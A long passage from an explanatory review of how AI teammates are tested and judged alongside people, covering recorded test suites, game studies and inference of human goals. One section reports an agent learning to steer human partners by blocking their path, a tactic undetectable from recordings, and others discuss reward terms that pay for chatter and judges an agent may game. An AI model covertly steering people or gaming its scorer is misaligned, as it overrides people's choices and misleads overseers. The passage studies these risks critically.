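A live test of one agent took about 2,200 five-minute games, or roughly 183 hours of play. In each game the setter had to think of a task, type it and wait for the agent, while a rater using the suite could skip through a video and place one mark. On average, the suite took less than a sixth of the human time, or at most about 30 hours per agent. The researchers used it to evaluate more than 500 agents. Testing them all live would have taken about 92,000 hours, or more than ten years of continuous play.

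The suite could also test agents that were too slow to play live. The researchers' largest agent was one of these, so the suite was the only way to score it on instructions from people. Such a score shows whether the agent makes good decisions when it has the time it needs, but a live partner would have to put up with the delay.

The main limitation is that the setter stands still once the agent takes over. The setter's recorded actions after that point were responses to a different solver, so replaying them would often have made no sense. The suite therefore can't test a conversation, or a task in which the agent hands an object to the setter.

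This could also disadvantage an agent that asks questions. Suppose the setter says to put the ball in the box, and there are two balls. Raters who marked live games for training were told to give a positive mark if the agent asked which ball the setter meant. In the suite, nobody would answer, so the agent would have to guess or run out of time. An agent that guessed at once could score higher, although many people would rather have the one that asks. Some raters of the suite also failed agents for unnecessary chat.

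The team considered two remedies. One is to split a conversation into several scenarios, each testing a single reply. Every reply then follows a conversation that a person has kept on track, so the test never shows what happens after the agent says something odd. The other remedy is to have a trained agent play the setter after the handover, which again relies on a simulated person. The method also requires software that can restore the world exactly as it was at the handover, so it would be very difficult to use outside a simulation.

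### Where live and recorded tests disagreed

In the 2020 study, the researchers tested agents with both replayed and live setters, and raters watched videos of both. The best agent succeeded 57.0% of the time with replayed setters and 59.0% with live ones, and all four agents ranked in the same order with both. The small difference may be because a live setter could see where the agent was going and keep out of its way. A replayed setter walks the recorded route even if the agent is standing on it, and can knock over objects that the agent needs.

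The mix of tasks may partly explain why the gap is only two percentage points, since the test with replayed setters left out requests to hand something over or to do two things in a row. The setter's role also partly explains the close match. After giving an instruction, the setter mostly watches, so there are few chances to adapt. In the 2019 Overcooked study, where two cooks in a narrow kitchen constantly get in each other's way, replacing a fixed human proxy with real people made a larger difference.

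In another case, tests drawn from recordings exposed a weakness that had not shown up in live play. The researchers trained one agent with replayed setters and another with software that had learned to imitate setters. The two did about equally well with live people, but the second did significantly worse on a suite of 162 scenarios from games in which people had tried to challenge the agent. On an older, easier suite, the two again did about equally well.

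Live scores aren't always a better measure than suite scores. In the live test, setters chose the tasks and tended to give weaker agents easier ones, which makes those agents look better than they are. A suite gives every agent the same tasks, including hard ones that people might not think of in five minutes. A live test could gain much of the same advantage if setters worked from a fixed list of difficult instructions, but it would then no longer show what people choose to ask for.

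### Learning a tactic that nobody recorded

The suite uses recordings to set up a test, but recordings can also teach an agent skills that the recorded players didn't show. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) trained Overcooked agents to steer their human partners, using recordings of pairs of people in which nobody had successfully done this.

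Behaviour cloning copies whatever the players did. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses the recordings to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. For each recorded step, training moves this estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the players received, s′ is the situation that followed, a′ is the action the agent would take there, and γ is the discount factor. In this way, value spreads backwards from a reward to the steps that can lead to it, even when the steps come from different recordings.

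Suppose that in one recording a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it on a counter near the partner. In another, a player sees a plate nearby, picks it up and delivers a soup ten steps later for 40 points. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, having a plate near the partner is worth about 36 points. Putting one there is then worth almost as much, even though the only player who did this gained nothing from it.

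This method can badly overestimate actions that no player tried, because the recordings contain nothing to correct the estimate. Hong and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

α [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_recorded) ]

The penalty is large when the agent gives high values to actions other than the recorded one, and α sets how much it counts.

The researchers changed the scoring so that ordinary play was no longer the best approach. In Asymmetric Advantages, a soup earned double if the person delivered it. In Forced Coordination, a soup made only of tomatoes earned double. The agent learned from 20 games of ordinary play and five in which one player, without the partner knowing, also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters.

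Ten people then played with the agents. The offline agent outscored an agent that copied all the recordings, another that copied the ten best games, and one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. In one round of Asymmetric Advantages, the offline agent put a plate on the counter near the person and went to fetch ingredients. The person dropped an onion and used the plate to serve the soup. Hong and colleagues found no example of this tactic in the recordings.

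In a second experiment, the agent also estimated the partner's current strategy from recent play. Tomato soups again earned double. When the person seemed to be heading for the onions, the agent blocked the way, and once the person turned to the tomatoes, it went back to work. All the agents scored about the same when paired with a program that always picked up onions and couldn't be steered. The new agent's advantage with people therefore came from changing the person's behavior rather than from cooking better.

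Scores also rose between the first and last 100 timesteps of a round, which Hong and colleagues took as further evidence of influence. This evidence is weaker, because a round starts with empty pots and no soup can be ready at first, so scores could rise without any influence.

The result narrows the claim that recordings can't show how a person will respond to a new agent. A new tactic can work if it leads to situations that people in the recordings have already faced. Someone in the recordings had found a plate nearby and picked it up, and it mattered little that no player had left it there on purpose. The recordings wouldn't show whether people would respond differently because an agent left the plate.

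It also makes recordings less useful for oversight, because a developer who read every recorded game would not have found the plate tactic or known to look for it. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong idea of what people want could use such influence to make them do worse, and they cite recommender systems as an existing example. In this kitchen, a one-line message about the tomato bonus would probably have worked as well as blocking the onions, and the person could have decided whether to go along with it.

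### Checking simulated people against real ones

Researchers often use recordings to build a simulated person and then test agents with it. According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), they rarely check whether agents that rank highly with software partners also do so with people. In Overcooked, tests with simulated partners that could adapt predicted NestRL's live success to within about four percentage points, but in two kitchens the leading agents ranked in the opposite order with people than with software partners. A study designed to test such rankings would have 100 people play alone and with each of four kinds of agent, then compare the agents relative to each person's baseline.

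Checks against further recordings are more common. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes human proxies, models that stand in for people, for Hanabi, a card game with limited hints. The models were trained to copy recorded games, then trained further to play better while staying close to human play. After this further training, they predicted actions in unseen recordings about as well as they had before it. In 50,000 games between proxies, two measures of playing style were nearly identical to those of people.

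This is good evidence that the proxies play like people when their partner also plays like a person. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an agent with a strange convention, because no recorded player encountered one.

*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) reports a more direct comparison, though in text rather than a shared world. A language model had to collect information from several simulated colleagues, each with their own documents. In some conversations, a person took the place of one colleague. The agent's results were similar with people, and slightly better, but it had to send more messages because people gave somewhat longer answers and asked more clarifying questions.

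The simulated colleagues therefore predicted the outcome better than they predicted the conversation. That may be enough for choosing between agents, but a developer relying on the simulations would have underestimated how much of people's time an agent would take up. The researchers had also asked participants to behave like respectful colleagues, which left out anyone impatient or uncooperative. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compares simulations with a user study for cases where the two sides' interests partly conflict, and describes the lack of such validation as a gap in earlier research.

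### Longer recordings and cheaper live sessions

Recordings have become much richer since the Playhouse. *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 10,000 hours of Minecraft play by over 10,000 people on a shared server. The recordings contain what each player saw, heard, said and did with the mouse and keyboard, aligned to the millisecond. Players can talk to anyone nearby, and voices get quieter with distance. The researchers set no tasks. They had not reset the world for a year, so a group could return to a base it had built months earlier.

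Such recordings contain behaviour that a 400-timestep kitchen round does not allow. Players formed teams, were more careful around other teams, and sometimes stole from each other. The researchers also influenced what players did by rewarding conversation. A language model rated conversations as they happened, and players who talked more and better earned extra time to play alone.

The accompanying test works somewhat like the Standardised Test Suite. The agent receives everything a player experienced up to a certain moment, followed by a spoken request from another player. It might have to press a key or say what it is holding. The test then compares the agent's response with the recorded one. Requiring an exact match can be too strict. When someone asked how far away a box was, the recorded player said "Hundred", so an agent that gave a better estimate would fail.

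The test covers one response at a time, and everyone in the recordings is human. He and colleagues' data could help train an agent to talk and act at the right moment. But it can't show whether players would trust that agent, give it orders or leave it out of their team, because none of them had encountered it.

Small live studies have become fairly cheap. Zhang and colleagues compared six agents by paying 73 participants $11 each, about $800 in total, for sessions with a median length of 34 minutes. The 119 participants in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* each earned $7 for about half an hour, plus a bonus of up to $3, for a total of about $830 to $1,190. These figures exclude recruitment fees and the researchers' time, which may well cost more.

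The cost of live testing depends mainly on how many agents a team wants to test and how precisely. At Zhang and colleagues' average rate of $19.46 an hour, the 183 hours of play in a Playhouse test would cost about $3,600 per agent, or $1.8 million for 500 agents. A team could use recordings to narrow hundreds of candidates to a handful, then test those with people. But the recorded test could eliminate an agent whose strengths only show when a partner responds, such as one that asks good questions.

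EMIP, the Minecraft platform by Terao and colleagues, is meant to make live sessions easier to set up. It comes in software containers that run the same way on different computers, and researchers can change the agent's language model or control program without rebuilding the rest. After a session, they can replay it and look up what each agent had seen at a given moment. This helps them tell whether an agent ignored something or never saw it, which is a common problem in live studies.

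The platform can also run the Minecraft world faster than normal, but this saves little time when people take part, because they still need time to think, speak and act. Terao and colleagues don't quantify how much money or effort the platform saves, and have not yet measured how well it performs with several participants connected at once.

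## Whether a winning teammate is a good teammate

Researchers have to choose how to measure success in a live test, and most tests so far have counted soups, blocks or completed instructions. People who play with an agent also care whether they can follow what it is doing and whether it leaves them anything to do. In the 2021 Overcooked study, for example, people clearly preferred the human-aware agent to another agent with which they delivered about as many soups.

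In studies that measured both score and people's preferences, the score did not fully predict which partner people wanted. Liking is also an imperfect measure of a good teammate, since people may like a partner because it compliments them or lets them take advantage of it.

### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams run through a maze and try to carry the other side's flag back to their own base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins.

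In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Thirty agents learned together over about 450,000 games, each played on a different map with teammates and opponents of similar skill. The agents saw only the screen image and the game's points.

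A win or loss after 4,500 actions gives an agent little idea of which ones helped. Each agent therefore had its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or a teammate capturing one. It learned to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ) ]

where ρₜ is the event at time t, w(ρₜ) is its value in the table, and γ is the discount factor. Population-based training, which Carroll and colleagues also used, spread the tables that led to more wins through the group. The whole procedure raises the team's chance of winning. It gives an agent no reason to be easy to play with unless this helps the team win.

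Forty people with experience of first-person games joined a tournament. Each played seven games in two-player teams, with people and agents assigned at random. They didn't know which players were agents, and they were not free to talk. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* adds that most of the teammates people preferred were machines.

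These ratings are hard to interpret because a strong teammate helps the team win, and people may call a teammate collaborative because their team won. Comparing ratings only between games with similar results would help separate collaboration from winning.

### Whether the agents won through individual skill

Carroll and colleagues warned that individual advantages can win games with little coordination, and the Capture the Flag agents had advantages of this kind. The agents hit with 80% of their tags and took 258 milliseconds to try to tag a newly visible opponent, while people hit with 48% and took 559 milliseconds.

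Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, and the agents still won more often than people. They also trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players won only 21% of their games against them. The delayed agents tagged about as often as people but did more with the flags. Fast reflexes therefore explain only part of the agents' advantage. The rest need not come from teamwork, because navigating a maze and predicting where a flag will be are also individual skills.

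One result seemed to show teamwork. No team of two people beat a pair of agents, but teams of one person and one agent did so 5% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. However, the same pattern would appear if each player simply contributed their own skill. The researchers' rating system, which they adapted from chess, assumes exactly this. It adds up the players' ratings and predicts that a team will win with probability

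P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the team's lead in total rating. Ignoring draws, a 5% chance means odds of 19 to 1 against the mixed team, which corresponds to a gap of about 510 points between a person and an agent. Two people would be twice as far behind two agents. The odds against them would be 19², or 361 to 1, and they would win about 0.3% of games. Forty people playing seven games each would probably never produce such a win, even if the agents did nothing in particular to help their teammates.

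A researcher could use the same formula to test teamwork, by estimating each player's rating from other games and checking whether a mixed team wins more often than the sum of those ratings predicts. If it wins less often, the players are probably getting in each other's way.

PBS reported a related criticism from Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, who said the agents weren't really collaborating as people do, because each responded individually to conditions in the game, while human players can check in with each other. The tournament had removed this human advantage by banning talking. In a separate study, two professional game testers who could talk freely practised against a fixed pair of agents on one complex map. After six hours, they were winning consistently, having mapped the routes the agents used most and told each other how to avoid them. When the map changed every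 game, they won only 25% of the time.

Players can coordinate without talking. In another test, there were no opponents, so tagging was useless. Two copies of the agent captured 37 flags a match, compared with 14 for the game's built-in bots. But each agent's partner was a copy of itself, so the test doesn't show how well an agent would share the work with a person.

Individual skill can also be a poor predictor of which team will win. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing three kinds of AI team in a game where teams of two fight to hold a zone for eight seconds. In the first, a language model chose about twice a second whether each player should head for the zone, fight, defend or retreat, and separately trained policies carried out its choices. The second followed hand-written rules, and the third used a single policy that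 had learned the whole task by trial and error.

Players with the single policy eliminated about two opponents for each time they were eliminated, by far the best ratio. Yet their teams lost 72% of games against the rule-based teams and 67% against the planning teams. These players tended to shoot from a distance and neglect the zone.

Fifteen people then played in human teams against each kind of agent. The planning agents won 25.6% of these games, the rule-based ones 13.3% and the single-policy ones 1.1%. Nine participants chose the planning agents as most like competent human players, and these agents also got the highest average rating for coordination. Because people met the agents only as opponents, the ratings don't show whether anyone would want them as teammates.

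### Playing alongside OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a set of agents for Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five. It trained with copies of itself in every position, for the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. After the agents beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that they could also play on a team with people, although they had never trained for this. Testers reported feeling supported by the agents and learning from them.

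One player, Sheever, recalled making a bad move and having an agent sacrifice its character to help. "He believed in me", Sheever said, adding that human teammates rarely did. But the agent may simply have learned to back up whatever a teammate started, because all its teammates in training were as skilled as it was. This is useful when the teammate has a good plan, but after a blunder the team may lose two characters instead of one, even if the player feels supported.

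The cooperative mode then opened to the public for a few days, and 18,689 players tried it, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. That is far more people than in any of the laboratory studies, but these players had chosen to take part, and many were probably curious about a famous system. A better measure of the agents as partners would be how often players came back for another game with them, compared with how often they returned to human teammates.

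### Two Hanabi partners with similar scores

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) measured both teams' scores and players' preferences in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and build five coloured piles in ascending order for a maximum of 25 points. They can spend one of a few hint tokens to tell their partner which cards have a certain colour or number. Players therefore have to work out why their partner chose a particular hint.

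The researchers chose the strongest available rule-based agent, SmartBot, whose rules are written by hand, and the strongest available learning-based agent, Other-Play. Other-Play is designed to work with partners it has never played with. Its training randomly relabels the colours for one player, so a pair can't settle on an arbitrary code that depends on a particular colour. In earlier tests, Other-Play had averaged 24.1 points with a copy of itself, 22.5 with unfamiliar software partners and 15.8 with people.

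Twenty-nine adults each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. After every game, they rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

The choice of agent made no significant difference to the score (t(158) = 0.374, p = .709), though with only 29 participants, this doesn't rule out a modest difference. But participants clearly preferred SmartBot to the learned agent on nearly every subjective measure. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that they found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

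Even ratings of how well the team was playing correlated only weakly with the score (r of about 0.28), so the score accounted for about 8% of the variation in them. Ratings of how well the agent itself was playing did not correlate significantly with the score.

Participants may have preferred SmartBot because most of them were experienced players and it uses common human conventions, so they could read its hints as they would a friend's. Beginners who knew no conventions might have had less reason to prefer it.

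Hanabi is turn-based, which makes some of this evidence clearer than a live game would. An agent can't win through quick reactions, and it can't do all the work while the person watches, because it needs the person's hints to know its own cards, so the difference in ratings must come from which moves the agents chose. But the study can't show how people feel about a partner that blocks their way or acts before they have finished thinking. Hanabi players can also take time to puzzle over a strange move, while in a live kitchen game the other chef may have made three more moves by then. Live play might also make an agent easier to read, though, because a chef who walks towards the onions shows the plan before carrying it out.

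A larger Hanabi study supports the finding about scores. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had agents play with one another and measured their behaviour, then collected the preferences of 241 people who had played with some of the agents. Several measures from the games between agents, including how varied an agent's actions were and how well it worked with other agents, predicted people's preferences better than the score a person and an agent achieved together. Developers can compute these measures before recruiting human players.

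### Warmth, competence and the choice to play alone

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied the impressions behind people's preferences. Psychologists have found that people quickly judge others on warmth (whether their intentions are good) and competence (whether they can carry out those intentions).

The researchers used Coins, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each player gains in the short run by taking every coin, but the pair does best if each takes only coins of their own colour.

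The researchers trained four agents by self-play, two selfish and two prosocial. The selfish agents maximized only their own reward, while the prosocial ones aimed for an equal balance between their own reward and the other player's. The researchers also made one agent of each type clumsy by overriding its chosen action half the time. As they expected, people rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the agents that weren't clumsy as more competent.

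In the first two studies, each person played 12 one-minute games and compared every pair of agents. The second study added 2 points to every outcome so nobody lost points. The third study kept this scoring, but each person played one game with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. An odds ratio above 1 means people preferred agents rated higher on that quality.

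| Study | Participants | Choice | Odds ratio for warmth | Odds ratio for competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | Which of two agents | 2.23 | 0.78 |
| Second | 99 | Which of two agents | 2.63 | 0.81 |
| Third | 301 | Same agent or alone | 2.10 | No significant effect |

In the third study, one more point of warmth would raise an even chance of staying with the agent to about 68%. A person's score also predicted preference, but less well than impressions did. By the researchers' measure, impressions explained 24% of the variation in choices in that study, and score explained 10%.

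The third study is the most convincing because people's choice took effect in the next game. But they rated the agent just before choosing, and may have wanted their choice to match their rating. Comparing them with a group that chose without filling in a questionnaire first would show whether rating the agent affected the choice.

McKee and colleagues were surprised that people preferred less competent agents, and they left the explanation to later research. One likely cause is that a skilled selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins, which fits with people preferring the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one. If that is the cause, the result wouldn't carry over to Overcooked, where both players lose when the agent drops a soup.

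Participants' comments also show a problem with using warmth as a target. One person said an agent was so nice that they felt bad taking its points, and another admitted stealing coins from an agent because it was easy. People probably liked the prosocial agents partly because they could exploit them.

### Training an agent for social quality

Most of these researchers used ratings to evaluate finished agents. *CollabBench* (2026) describes a way to train a language model directly on ratings. Its two environments are an extended version of Overcooked with messaging and a simulated home where two players fetch household items. The simulated partners are language models with different personalities, such as an anxious player who hesitates and sends many messages.

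The benchmark measures how well the pair does the task and three social qualities. Helpfulness means giving clear, relevant support, trustfulness means interpreting the partner's instructions correctly and carrying them out reliably, and empathy means adapting to the partner's state. Another language model reads short stretches of play and subtracts points for faults.

During training, the agent receives a reward for the result of the whole game and a social reward at every step:

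R_social = R_format + R_message + R_judge

The first term is 1 if the output is valid. The second is 1 if the agent uses its turn to send a message. The third is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, for how well the step suits this partner. The researchers hoped the judge would discourage empty chatter, but a valid message that it scores at 0 still earns 2 points, the same as a valid physical action with a perfect score. Only the reward for finishing the task then gives the agent a clear reason to fetch something instead of sending another message.

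The method still had a useful effect. When the researchers trained the same small model for efficiency alone, it got faster but gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. Such an agent might score well while giving a person little chance to follow or change its plans.

Fifteen people then tried three versions of the model in the simulated home. Both trained versions needed significantly fewer steps than the original. Participants rated the version with the social reward much higher on all three social qualities, and described the other trained version as efficient but cold. The sample was small, but this is better evidence than the results with simulated partners, where the same language model played the partners and judged the agent.

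The benchmark's results show how uncertain such judgements can be. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 both its partner's profile and the scoring principles, its empathy score rose from 2.27 to 3.47 as one chef and from 2.52 to 3.46 as the other. The game score rose slightly in the first role and fell slightly in the second. The model may have adapted better to its partner, or it may have tailored what it wrote to the scoring principles.

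### Rewarding what the person gains

Another approach is to reward an agent for what its human teammate achieves. Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, using *Honor of Kings*, a team battle game for phones. They first estimated how far people would reach their own goals in the game without special help. They then trained agents to raise people above that baseline while still playing to win. In simplified form, the agent's reward is

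R = R_win + β(G − G₀)

where G is what the person achieves, G₀ is the baseline, and β sets how much the difference counts. Suppose a player usually reaches three of their goals in a match. An agent that wins the match alone while the player reaches two earns less than one that wins and helps the player reach five.

Subtracting the baseline keeps the agent from getting credit for what a skilled player would have done anyway. The method still depends on the designers choosing the right goals. An agent that keeps setting up easy attacks doesn't help a player who wants to practise defending, even if the designers counted attacks as a goal.

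An earlier study by the same group, *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao and colleagues, 2023), gave people and agents a shared set of commands for coordinating their plans. Researchers can also use such commands to measure people's control over the agent, by logging each request and checking whether the agent followed it. An agent shouldn't follow every request blindly, but the person needs to know when it has declined one.

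### Whether ratings only reward pleasantness

A sceptic might reply that ratings mostly show which agent people find agreeable, and that training on them would produce agents that flatter their partners and let them win. The results from Coins and the reward for messages in CollabBench give this worry some support.

The Hanabi study is harder to explain this way. Neither agent could chat or praise anyone, or hand over points, since the two players shared a score. Participants' complaints were about whether they could understand and rely on their partner, which are practical matters for anyone who has to decide when to step in. People don't always enjoy friendliness either. In the box-colouring game of Shaji and colleagues, some participants wanted less praise from the agent.

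McKee and colleagues recommended measuring preferences routinely but warned that they "are not a panacea" for aligning AI with human values. They also noted that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. This suggests using ratings to find problems but being more cautious about training on them. If researchers train an agent to raise its empathy score, they need another measure to tell whether the person is better off.

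### What else to measure

The most direct addition is to test participants' understanding by having them predict the agent's next moves. A participant may agree with "I understand the agent's intentions" and still be wrong. The share of moves predicted correctly doesn't depend on how agreeable the agent is. Researchers should compare that share with the accuracy of a simple guess, because an agent that stands still is very easy to predict.

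Trust ratings need a similar check. Siu and colleagues distinguish trust from its calibration, which is whether a person's trust matches what the agent can do. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks and people expect it to complete 70%. If a friendlier version also completes 60% but people expect 90%, its trust rating is higher but the pair is less safe. Researchers can measure calibration by asking people to predict the result before each task and comparing their predictions with what happens.

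Researchers should also measure how much influence the person has on the game. They could ask some participants to change the plan halfway through, for example by leaving one pot free, then record how long the agent takes to adjust and how much work the person has to redo. Two agents with equal scores and ratings could differ greatly on this test. An agent that wins by doing everything itself before the person can object would also do badly on it.

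A human partner is a useful baseline for all these measures. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for cooperation using data from 409 people. In its Hanabi study, each of 94 participants played two rounds with another person and two with each of two agents, so a researcher can see whether a low rating reflects the agent or the difficulty of the game.

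Finally, researchers could ask people to choose a partner again after several sessions, once the novelty has worn off and they have seen the agent fail. They could also have people play without the agent. OpenAI's testers said they had learned from their agent teammates, and a few games without them before and after would have shown whether this was true.

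## Whether values can be read from how people play

Ratings and questionnaires collected after a game show what people wanted from a partner. An agent helping during the game has to infer this mostly from what the person does. Agents have done so in experiments where the researchers listed the possible wants in advance. But the same moves can fit several different wants, and what a person wants in a game may be a poor guide to what they value outside it.

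### From an action to a goal

Most methods use Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. When the person acts, the agent raises the probability of the goals that made the action likely:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(a | θ′) P(θ′)

P(θ) is the probability of goal θ before the action a, and P(θ | a) is the probability after it. The agent also needs a model of the person, P(a | θ), which gives the chance that someone with goal θ would take this action. A common choice is

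P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β Q(a; θ))

where Q is the reward that someone with goal θ can expect after the action, and β sets how reliably people pick the better action. If β is 0, they act at random and the agent can't learn anything from them.

Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to a person wanting onion soup and wanting tomato soup, and the person steps towards the tomatoes. Suppose also that this step is worth 2 points more than a step towards the onions to someone who wants tomato soup, and 2 points less to someone who wants onion soup. With β at 1, a person who wants tomato soup would take the step about 88% of the time, and a person who wants onion soup about 12%. The probability that the person wants tomato soup therefore rises from 50% to 88%, and another such step would raise it to 98%. If the person had instead fetched a plate, which both soups need, the probability would have stayed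 at 50%.

### Doing the task and showing the goal

This model describes a person who simply does the task, whereas the person in the office supplies game gave up a little value to inform the robot. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combined this idea with models from cognitive science. Here the person acts partly to teach, and the robot interprets each action with that in mind.

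*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compared the possible pairings of a literal or pedagogic person with a literal or pragmatic robot. A literal person just does the task, and a literal robot assumes that the person is literal. A pedagogic person picks actions that would inform a literal robot, and a pragmatic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

In their example, a robot knows that pavement is safe to walk on but not whether grass is. It watches a person who could take either route. If grass is safe, a literal person takes the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is safe. Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that grass is off limits, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, raises that probability to two thirds. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person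 is pedagogic, raises it to nearly 100%. If grass is in fact safe and the person took the pavement for no particular reason, the pragmatic robot is now nearly certain of a rule that doesn't exist.

### A shape that the literal robot won't build

The literal reading can fail more seriously. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac describe a person and a robot who take turns placing four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns the team a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

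A literal person who wants the wide shape has only one good move, which is to place a block at the side. A literal person who wants the L can place a block at the side or on top, because the robot can add the other one, and so chooses each half the time. Let b be the robot's initial belief that the person wants the wide shape. After it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

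After one move, a literal robot's belief in the wide shape can't exceed this limit, however rational it assumes the person to be. If b is 0.2, the limit is 0.4/1.2, or one third. The robot still assigns the L twice the probability of the wide shape, so it completes the L by placing its own block on top.

The person can't avoid this by placing a block on top. That move is wrong for the wide shape, so the robot would be sure that the person wanted the L and would finish it with a block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, the person gets the L whatever they do. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, although nobody designed it to resist correction.

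The example leaves out moves a person would have in a richer world, such as breaking a misplaced block in Minecraft. Lazarski and Fisac also exclude odd moves, such as placing a block far away, which might make a robot unsure enough to stop. The limit on inferring values matters most when the robot's next action is hard to undo.

### How the pragmatic reading gets past the limit

A pragmatic robot calculates what a person would do if they expected a literal robot to respond. It assumes the literal robot usually picks the better move but sometimes picks the other, using the same formula as for the person, with β = 1.

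With b at 0.2, this imagined robot would follow a block at the side with another at the side about 34% of the time, and a block on top with another on top about 12% of the time. The table shows the average points the team would earn.

| What the person wants | Person places at the side | Person places on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L now has a reason to place a block on top, because a block at the side might lead the robot to build the wide shape. The two goals now have different best moves, so the pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape and a block on top to mean the L. If the person always picks the better move, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 1 after a block at the side, even if it started very low.

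The signal doesn't hinder progress here, since a block on top is as useful for the L as one at the side. Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signal and no signal hinders progress toward the goal. A person with only two possible moves can't give each of three goals its own signal. In the Minecraft study, a single move could narrow down the possible goal houses but not identify the right one.

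### People may not act to inform

The pragmatic robot also needs people to behave as it expects. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, as the robot initially believes. The table shows how often each robot would build the right shape.

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does badly with literal people because, when they want the L, half of them place a block at the side without intending it as a signal. It does better than the literal robot only if more than half of the people who want the L act to inform the robot.

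Milli and Dragan proved that the same ranking holds in any game where both players share the payoff, so a pragmatic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person. The proof takes three steps. First, the pragmatic robot's policy is the best reply to a pedagogic person, so switching to a literal robot can't raise that pair's payoff. Second, a literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one. Third, the literal robot's policy is the best reply to a literal person, so switching to a pragmatic robot can't raise that pair's payoff.

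They then used data from 60 people who had crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose the player 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules for a robot to infer. Some participants only earned points for their own route. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and also earned that learner's points. Those teaching were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

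With both groups, the literal robot inferred the rules at least as well as the pragmatic one. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse, though not significantly. One reason is that only 70% of these people fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, still better than the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

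A model that predicts people's actions better doesn't necessarily infer their goals better. Suppose a robot has nine recorded first moves. Of the three by people who wanted onion soup, one was to the plates and two were to the onions. Of the six by people who wanted tomato soup, two were to the plates and four were to the tomatoes. An accurate model gives both groups a one-third chance of going to the plates, so if the robot starts by treating the soups as equally likely, a move to the plates doesn't change its estimate. A worse model that raises this chance to two thirds for people who want tomato soup makes tomato the better guess, which is right in two of the three cases. The example, adapted from one by Milli and Dragan, works only because the robot starts with a wrong estimate of how common each goal is, as real robots often will.

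Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of the person is right. The block example supports this. The literal robot makes errors only with people who want the wide shape, and no move they make can change the result. A person who wants the L and gets the wide shape from a pragmatic robot can learn to place the block on top next time. People in the grid experiment couldn't learn this way because they never saw what the learner did. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only by calculation. A live experiment in which people play repeatedly with each robot would show whether they learn how to signal what they want to it, and how many mistakes they make first.

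### The partner who wants tomato soup

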